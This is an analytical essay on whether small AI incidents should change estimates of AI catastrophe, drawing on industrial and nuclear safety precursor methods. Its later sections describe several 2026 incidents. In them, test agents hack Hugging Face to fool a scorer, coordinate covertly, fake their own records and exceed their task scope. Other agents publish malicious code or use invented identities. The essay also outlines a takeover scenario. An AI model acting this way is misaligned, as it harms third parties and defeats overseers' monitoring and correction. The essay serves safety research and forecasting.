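The same arithmetic shows how a forecaster could learn a great deal from present harms without changing their headline estimate. Suppose they start with C = 0.01, N = 0.09 and ignorance of 0.90, which gives a probability of 10%. Over two years they study a series of AI incidents, some showing that developers can't control their systems and others showing that people can repair the damage. They end with C = 0.05, N = 0.45 and ignorance of 0.50. Their probability is still 10%, but Belief has risen from 1% to 5% and Plausibility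 has fallen from 91% to 55%.

Lohn acknowledges that experts would still be putting numbers on things they can't measure, and that they have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities. The standard rules for combining opinions can also give very different results. If two experts claim no ignorance and assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe, one rule treats their disagreement as ignorance and yields a Plausibility of 32%, while another redistributes it among the outcomes on which they agree and yields 4.2%.

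His practical suggestion, which doesn't depend on these rules, is that anyone who asks an expert for a probability of catastrophe should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it. Asking those two questions again after an incident could reveal a change in the expert's view of the evidence even if the probability stays the same.

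## Whether small accidents predict large ones in other fields

Forecasters who set aside today's AI harms assume that small accidents reveal little about the chance of a disaster, and their critics assume the opposite. Safety engineers have argued about the same question for almost a century, and they have had far more accidents to study, in factories, refineries and nuclear plants.

### Heinrich's triangle

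In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of industrial safety, published the best-known claim that small accidents predict large ones. According to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he had worked with around 1,500 organizations and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. Those 300 accidents damaged equipment or materials and could have hurt someone.

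Later writers drew these figures as a triangle and built a theory on them. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) identifies two basic claims in this theory, that minor and severe accidents occur in a regular ratio and that they have similar causes. If both were true, a company could estimate its risk of a death by counting minor accidents, and reduce that risk by preventing them. Heinrich thought the shared cause was mostly human carelessness. He blamed 88% of accidents on people's unsafe acts and 10% on unsafe machines, and considered the other 2% unavoidable.

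Heinrich's triangle still has followers, but Fred Manuele, a critic within the safety profession, pointed out that Heinrich had changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Heinrich's original files do not exist, so nobody can check his work. Manuele's *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) urged the profession to abandon two myths: that workers' unsafe acts are the main cause of accidents, and that a company with fewer accidents will have correspondingly fewer severe injuries. This account of the myths comes from the blog post *Heinrich*, which repeats them from a summary of the article.

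The ratio fails as a general law because it combines accidents with different causes. Suppose a factory has 330 accidents a year, of which 250 are slips and cuts. Better floors and gloves could cut the total by three-quarters without changing the chance of a boiler explosion. Small accidents can still be a good guide to large ones of the same kind. A building site where people often fall off ladders will probably have more fatal falls too.

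Heinrich's figures also stop at major injuries. They don't include a ratio of major injuries to catastrophes, so nobody could use them to calculate a probability of extinction from a count of AI incidents.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. At the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries.

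Engineers in the industry distinguish between personal safety (protecting workers from injuries such as slips and falls) and process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous chemicals). BP had made real progress on personal safety. The panel concluded that the company had mistakenly taken its declining injury rates as a sign that process safety was also acceptable, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*.

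BP's injury rate was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion because handrails and good boots prevent falls but do nothing about an overfilled tank. This supports forecasters who treat different kinds of harm separately. But BP's mistake was to be reassured by its low injury rate. A forecaster who ignores a rise in deepfake fraud because it has nothing to do with misaligned AI should also ignore a fall in fraud, and should not be reassured by a low number of injuries.

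BP also neglected better evidence. The company tracked some measures relevant to process safety but did not understand or accept what they showed, according to the Department of Energy's *Safety Culture Weakness Cited in BP Accident* (2007). In 2003, two years before the explosion, BP's own auditors had found a "checkbook mentality" at the refinery. Merritt (2007), who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress this meant that budgets were too small to deal with risks the company had already identified. The underfunding was a warning about process safety even though it had not yet injured anyone.

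### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for finding and quantifying such warnings. In 1978 a committee reviewing an early study of reactor risk recommended that the NRC analyse the precursors of major accidents. In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and that summer the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

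The analysts use event trees. An event tree is a diagram that starts with a fault, such as a loss of outside electricity, and splits at each safety barrier according to whether the barrier works or fails. Some of the branches end in damage to the reactor's core. When something goes wrong at a real plant, the analysts:

1. treat the barriers that failed as certain to fail;
2. give each remaining barrier its usual probability of failing, based on operating records and tests;
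3. allow for the chance that operators fix the problem or find a way round it;
4. add up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage.

Suppose a fault damages the core only if three independent backups all fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. After the fault alone, the probability of core damage is 1 in a million. If two backups also fail, it is 1 in 100. Nobody has been hurt in either case, but core damage was ten thousand times more likely in the second.

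Sometimes equipment is broken but nothing happens that would require its use. The analysts then calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while the equipment was out of action, counting at most a year of that time.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) normally counts an event at a nuclear plant as a precursor if it carried an estimated chance of reactor core damage of at least one in a million. A precursor is "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. If a fault actually disrupted the plant's operation, the minimum can be higher than one in a million, depending on the plant.

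The highest-scoring events include a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975. An engineer used a candle to look for air leaks in a wall seal and set fire to cables. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and its operators could no longer monitor the core's power. They shut the reactor down by hand and cooled it with relief valves and pumps that normally did other jobs.

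The core survived, but the NRC puts the probability of core damage at 0.4. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* explains that the probability was so high because the substitute pumps and power supplies were less thoroughly tested than proper safety equipment, and because workers had so little time that a single mistake could have ruined their improvised repairs.

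Visible damage is a poor guide to these scores. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, badly damaged a second transformer and triggered an automatic shutdown. The fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the fire. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the probability of core damage as six in a million, too low for the fire to count as a precursor at that plant. In 2002 the NRC recorded cracked nozzles, a damaged reactor vessel head and emergency equipment that might have clogged at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. No accident had begun, but those faults scored six in a thousand, a thousand times as high as the Waterford fire.

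The number of precursors can also be misleading. Of the 74 that the analysts found between 2015 and 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A yearly count of AI incidents gives every event the same weight, so it could rise or fall a lot without any change in the risk of catastrophe.

### Whether precursors predicted anything

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Eighteen months later a relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island, in an accident that destroyed the reactor. The Davis-Besse event was a real warning, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not yet have a programme for scoring accident precursors. It later estimated the chance that the event would have led to core damage at one in a thousand.

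The evidence from the totals is less clear. For its first study, the programme examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these it estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years, or about one every four years in a fleet of 100 reactors. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was a fourteenth as high, or about one every 60 years for the same size of fleet.

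No American commercial reactor has suffered severe core damage since Three Mile Island, which fits the later estimate much better than the first. Sattison reports that safer equipment explained the drop in the estimates, but the first may have been too high, and one accident is too little evidence to tell. He also warns against reading long-term trends into the programme's results, because its methods kept changing. Precursors are better evidence about which barriers are weak than about exactly how often disasters happen.

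### Incidents on the path to disaster

The refinery and reactor cases suggest that an incident helps forecasters estimate the risk of a disaster if it is one of the steps by which the disaster would happen, or if it shows that a barrier against the disaster can fail. This is true regardless of how much harm the incident does.

A backup pump is more likely to fail at a plant with unreliable backups, where a meltdown is also more likely. A worker is about as likely to sprain an ankle at a safe plant as at a dangerous one, so a sprained ankle has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

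An incident can also show that barriers depend on one another. Unit 1 at Browns Ferry had several emergency cooling systems, and a fire started by a candle disabled them all. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have made this seem almost impossible. Sceptics who rely on the checkpoints argument make a similar calculation, so they should learn more from one incident in which a single cause defeats several safeguards than from many in which one safeguard fails alone.

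The rule becomes much less useful if a forecaster can extend the path as far back as they like. Underfunding left known risks at Texas City unaddressed, but if small budgets and commercial haste count as part of the path, so does almost every accident at a careless company. A forecaster could also define the path narrowly to exclude whatever has just happened. The NRC's analysts limit this problem by starting from models written before the event. They sometimes revise a model to fit what occurred, but other analysts and the plant's owner then review the work.

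### A fraud and a deleted database

The barriers that failed in the Arup fraud were the employee's suspicion of the first message, his ability to recognize his colleagues, and whatever checks the firm and its banks applied to the 15 transfers. These protect against theft, but none of them prevents an AI system from acquiring the wrong aims or resisting correction. So a forecaster using the NRC's method to estimate the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI would probably discard the fraud at the first screening, as the NRC does with about 85% of the reports it receives.

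The one exception is that a misaligned system might need to impersonate people to get money or access to computers, in which case an employee's ability to spot an impostor would help stop it too. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk from that path at 4%, assuming an 80% chance that impersonation would succeed. If the fraud persuades them that 90% is more realistic, their estimate rises to 4.5%.

The Replit deletion has a clearer connection to catastrophe from misaligned AI, because some of the safeguards that failed are ones developers would also rely on to control a much more capable system.

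| Barrier | In the Replit deletion |
|---|---|
| The agent obeys an explicit order | Failed |
| The agent cannot alter live data | Missing or too weak |
| The agent reports accurately what it has done | Failed |
| A person notices the problem | Held |
| Someone can restore the data | Held |
| The company can change the product | Held |

The last three barriers held easily. The agent's false message might have discouraged Jason Lemkin from trying to recover his data, but the public accounts contain no sign that the agent tried to stop him or to prevent Replit from changing it. The deletion was therefore a precursor that stopped far short of catastrophe. A forecaster should still learn more from it than from the fraud, even though the fraud did more lasting damage.

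### What AI forecasters lack

Nobody can calculate a score for the Replit deletion, because AI researchers have not agreed on a sequence of events that would lead to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh, for example, distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes, and different events would lead to each. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, broadly agree that a core melts because it loses its cooling, and their first event trees covered only four starting faults.

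Forecasters also lack failure rates for AI systems. Nuclear plants test their pumps and generators regularly, so analysts know how often the equipment failed and out of how many attempts. The public knows that one Replit agent ignored a freeze on changes, but not how many agents have obeyed such a freeze. Developers can measure obedience in tests, but a system that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. Even an accurate rate could soon be out of date, because a new model may be much better than the last at getting past a barrier.

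AI also lacks full incident reporting. American nuclear plants must by law report every failure of a safety function. Because the NRC keeps inspectors at each plant and the penalties are severe, compliance is "virtually absolute", according to Sattison. If an AI agent ignored an order and did no damage, the incident might be very informative, but it would probably never reach a newspaper or the public incident counts.

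AI forecasters could start with imperfect models. The NRC's first models were generic and ignored most differences between plants, but Sattison considers them adequate for estimating industry-wide risk. However, the NRC already knew clearly what accident it was trying to prevent, and it had a legal right to the reports.

### What an accident sequence for AI might contain

Barrett and colleagues offer a starting point. Their method comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who also sat on the Baker Panel, and it can identify ways an accident could happen even if every component works as its designers intended. Barrett and colleagues consider a simple loop in which people send commands to a system that contains AI and receive information back. They list ways in which each part could fail:

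- **The people's rules.** Safety rules may be missing or outdated, or people may react too slowly. They may also refuse to switch off a system they have come to depend on.
- **The people's understanding.** They may believe the AI pursues the goal they intended when it has learned another, or underestimate what it can do. It may have behaved well only because it knew it was being tested.
- **The AI system.** It may obey only the commands that suit its own goals.
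- **The connections.** The AI may send false information back, or reject a genuine command by claiming that the person who sent it is an impostor.

Barrett and colleagues describe an imaginary case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag bomb plots. Staff check samples of the conversations, including ones the agent did not flag. The failures they describe could form a sequence: an update makes the agent miss more threats, the staff miscalculate its error rate, the agency relies on it too heavily to withdraw it, and a bomb goes off in a crowd. Each step before the bomb would be a precursor that an auditor could look for, and none would have hurt anyone.

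These weaknesses often build up slowly. Leveson observes that organizations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. Investigators then tend to focus on the event that triggered the accident and neglect the decline before it. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a government that relaxes its AI rules after a quiet period that was partly luck. A year without serious accidents is mild evidence of safety, but a forecaster should also ask whether the quiet year led people to remove any barriers.

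The list falls well short of an event tree. It contains no probabilities and is not presented as complete, and the paper leaves open whether the method would work for AI far beyond human ability. Some researchers cited in the paper doubt that calculations based on the failure of separate components can describe loss of control. Pump failures in a reactor are not coordinated to defeat its operators, but a capable AI system that understood its safeguards might disable several together. Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates would then badly understate the danger. The analysis also leaves out systems in which several AI agents interact, so it cannot be applied directly to the attack on Hugging Face.

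## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 fit the categories

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute disclosed incidents in which AI agents under test broke into real computer systems or tried to. These incidents are harder to classify than a deepfake fraud. No person wanted the harm, which rules out misuse. But the agents attacked other people's systems to complete their tasks, so the incidents were more than task failures. In the largest one, many of the agents had recognized that such attacks were out of bounds.

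### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not plan to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated from the rest.

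Afterwards the company let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were running on the research model.

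According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used other people's login credentials, ran their own code inside Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking anyone (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026) and made the connection only on 20 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

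### What the agents were trying to do

The agents first appeared to have broken in to steal the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues found a stranger explanation in the agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces as it works through a task.

Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and believed from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. Most of those who attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flag, without attacking Hugging Face.

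The evidence about motive is imperfect. The investigators had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and the solutions for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis, and they concede that a model that had taken part in the attack might have described it too charitably. OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

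Both accounts describe cheating on a test, and neither suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The agents often recognized that they were exceeding their task. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few held back, including one that refused to take part because the activity was malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering. A search of about 1,300 agent records found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

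Some agents also faked entries in their own records, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 records contain such entries. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning about them was always directed at the automated scorer rather than at people. Their focus on the scorer is only partly reassuring, because people would have to rely on the same records to find out what an agent had done.

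### Anthropic's tests and the British tests

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, summarizes two more disclosures from the same weeks.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The incidents involved six runs and three models, and the earliest was in April. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left a real connection open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 computers outside the test. Before publishing it, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a genuine attack on the real internet and "not okay", but then concluded that the environment was staged.

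Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this low rate doesn't show how often Claude would break in when it could, because most of those runs presumably gave it no route to real systems. The Hugging Face figures give a better indication. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that agents had also taken unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, most of them by a Claude Mythos 5 agent. The institute had given the agents internet access and deliberately run the models without their developers' cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who recognised the attempt and rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of harm,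 but said this was the first time that risks from autonomy and deception had clearly appeared in the real world without anyone specifically prompting the behaviour.

### Malfunction, misalignment or loss of control

All three incidents count as malfunctions in the broad sense, because an AI system overstepped its task and nobody intended the harm. The attack on the water utility was misuse, because people set out to break in and used Claude to do it. Misuse depends on whether a person wanted the victim attacked, not on how much of the work the AI system did, since Claude did much of the work in that attack too.

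The Hugging Face attack is also the clearest case of misalignment. OpenAI wanted to measure a skill and the agents wanted a passing score, which they pursued by means that their instructions ruled out. OpenAI itself described the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". (Jason Lemkin's deleted database left room for doubt because the Replit agent might simply have blundered. Hundreds of agents working together for days did not blunder into Hugging Face.)

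Anthropic's case is weaker evidence of misalignment. A system with the aims its developers intended might attack a real company if it had been wrongly told that the company was part of an exercise. However, Claude noticed signs that the target might be real, then concluded that it was part of the exercise and continued. A forecaster could reasonably interpret that conclusion as either an honest mistake or motivated reasoning.

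The narrow definition of loss of control requires that people cannot correct or stop the system, so whether any of these incidents qualify depends on what "cannot" means. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time between 8 and 20 July, but it didn't know what they were doing. Once it found out, it stopped the tests within hours. This was a less serious failure than having no control at all, but a more serious one than Lemkin's, since he noticed the deletion and recovered his data.

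### The five warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology published its scale in February 2026, with five warning levels above a baseline of 0. The scale's seven warning signs include deception, manipulation, acquiring resources without authorization, and skilfully pursuing a goal that developers did not intend.

| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs in research, testing or real use |
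| 1 | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign; the behaviour is still sporadic |
| 3 | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more signs in the same system; signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Widespread real incidents; three or more signs in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
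| 5 | Control mechanisms have broken down, corrections do not work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

In August IST placed the summer's incidents at Level 2. Its analysts reasoned that the behaviour had moved from test environments to real systems, and that all the incidents showed the same sign: agents acquiring resources without authorization. They considered the British case the most worrying because the agent had also used deception and manipulation.

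That reasoning supports at least Level 2, but the scale's wording could allow a higher level. IST's analysts found two signs in the Hugging Face attack, and two signs in the same system belong at Level 3. They found three in the British case, and three in a single case belong at Level 4. The level descriptions join many conditions with "and/or", so it is unclear how many an incident must meet. A stricter reader could argue for Level 1 because every incident began in a controlled test, but that ignores where the agents ended up.

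IST's *Q&A* (2026) about its scale gives a better reason to stop short of Level 4. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation, and in these incidents they could.

IST published its assessment on 6 August, almost three weeks before OpenAI and the METR team released their reports. Its analysts did not yet have the evidence that agents had falsified records, or the full account of how 700 of them had organized an attack. Level 3 seems the better fit now, because growing sophistication is one of its conditions and the agents' coordination was a large advance on earlier incidents.

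### The events that forecasters named in 2023

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who were worried about AI and people who were not which future events would change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Some of the events they named were warning shots that killed people. No one has reported a death from the 2026 incidents, so they were not warning shots of this kind.

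Another was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Wijk and colleagues investigated seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. They did not test what agents could do if they tried to survive, so they did not make that finding.

Their evidence is stronger for some of these abilities than for others. The agents certainly acquired resources, including credentials and computing power that belonged to others. They did not need to copy themselves to pass on their work. The agent that set up the message board wrote up its notes for a new agent that OpenAI had launched with the same task and a larger budget. The agents also did badly at avoiding shutdown. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including every main coordinator of the attack. The investigators think some outside process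 probably killed them. When Hugging Face revoked the remaining agents' access, some of them noted this and decided to wait.

Of the events that forecasters named, the one that comes closest to having happened is, roughly, a developer disabling an AI system because it has sought power. OpenAI did disable one. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, except for one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July. OpenAI says that on 25 July it ended training and use of the model and others derived from it, and locked away the model's files.

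It is harder to say whether the model had sought power. Two-thirds of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators examined showed a broader interest in gaining infrastructure or credentials, and some obtained administrator rights far beyond what their task required. But they sought these things to pass a test. OpenAI calls the behaviour "reward hacking", which means earning a reward in a way the developer did not intend.

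People who worry about misaligned AI expect systems to seek power as a means to other goals, so it would be odd to exclude this case because the agents were pursuing another goal. A sceptic could fairly answer that the forecasters were picturing a system already in public use, or one that sought lasting power. Anyone who named this event in advance should now decide whether it has happened, and justify that decision without appealing to its effect on their estimate.

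### Loss of control on a small scale

The case for calling the Hugging Face attack a small loss of control rests partly on events that began in May. That month, agents in training started leaving one another messages, and an internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal service that many tests shared. Staff discovered this on 5 July, took the service offline, fixed the weakness and replaced the service with a clean copy, which erased the agents' messages. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next evening agents had found a new way to communicate.

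OpenAI had therefore corrected its systems once, but the correction lasted about a day. The same thing happened again after the attack, when on 19 July agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

The behaviour also came from the training meant to teach the model its job. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards in training by cheating or by probing systems outside their task. Both became more common over the runs that contributed to the research model. Nobody had asked for either, and the developers measured the increase only after the attack.

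The agents also used their freedom in new ways. They divided up the work, set rules for shared tools and pressured one another to make sacrifices. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing because the results might help the others. This is worrying for developers who plan to have AI agents monitor other AI agents, since these agents readily sided with each other.

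In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes how a similar group of agents could go much further. It might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disable the tools meant to find it, and recruit newer, more capable models as the company built them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to the same agents, until they controlled the development of their successors. Cotra stresses that the agents in July were not trying hard to be stealthy. They left a clear trail because they were worried about a scorer rather than people, and she doubts that a later group would be so easy to trace.

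### Faulty tests and poor containment

The other reading is that OpenAI built a test that encouraged cheating, removed the safeguards and failed to monitor what happened. The company calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required several unusual conditions at once.

The first condition was impossible tasks. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with a solvable task had much less reason to look for a way out. OpenAI had also given some agents far more time to think than its customers can buy, and agents with more time were more likely to reach the board. There they received requests from other agents, and they had learned in training that cooperating with them was useful.

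To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the protections that its public products use. When it later tested models with the standard instructions and tools from those products, their tendency to break into other systems fell by as much as a hundredfold. It also found that its usual automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

People also missed chances to intervene. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). IST found that in every incident it reviewed, some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was a route to the internet.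 One reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not run the test on machines with no connection to anything else.

If this reading is right, the attack would be almost no evidence about superintelligence, and the remedy is ordinary security work. OpenAI has started on that work, with stricter isolation, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and a central team for incidents.

### How much each reading explains

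Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them attacked it after recognizing that they shouldn't. A properly sealed test would have prevented the harm, but the model would have been just as willing to cause it, and OpenAI might not have found out.

The hundredfold reduction is the strongest counterevidence, because it suggests that this willingness depends heavily on circumstances. But the figure is preliminary and comes from OpenAI, which designed the measurement after the attack. A hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent started the message board.

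Safety engineers consider an incident informative if it shows that a barrier on the path to disaster can fail. Several barriers failed here when the agents disregarded the limits of their task and escaped an environment built to contain them, and when staff misjudged an alert. These barriers would also matter against a much more capable system. Hugging Face's own detection and OpenAI's ability to turn the model off both held, but a more capable system might have been harder to detect and turn off.

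A forecaster who favours the containment reading may think the agents' behaviour was predictable given the set-up, but they should still learn from the fact that a leading AI company created that set-up and kept it running after a warning. An estimate of catastrophe has to include the chance that developers will be careless with more dangerous systems, and that chance now looks higher than it did in June.

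Neither reading is complete, because nobody independent has examined the most important questions. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. In late July, just before it agreed the scope with OpenAI, METR had called for more than this. It wanted AI companies to investigate what drives agents to misbehave and how training produced those motives, ideally using independent researchers (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

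### Alarm, demands and changed estimates

Many people reacted to the attack, but few published a new probability of catastrophe. Advocacy groups asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee requested a briefing, and several state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could support all of these demands for accountability.

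Calls for a slowdown don't show that people have revised their estimates either, since a person might have wanted a slowdown for years and spoken up only when it became politically possible. The August forum post did give a revision with a date, but most of that revision came from a change of method.

Cotra said the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, starting from the cheating of six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or opened a file of answers. She was comparing the severity of these events, not estimating the probability of a takeover. Someone could agree with her and still think a takeover very unlikely, if they expect the remaining steps to be much harder than the earlier ones.

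She made one prediction that people can check, in an explanation she added to her post on 30 August. She expects that within about six months the most advanced agents will be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. She did not predict that they would do it, or that a takeover would follow by then. If evaluators test for this ability and still find agents well short of it in March 2027, that would count against her view of how quickly the danger is growing.
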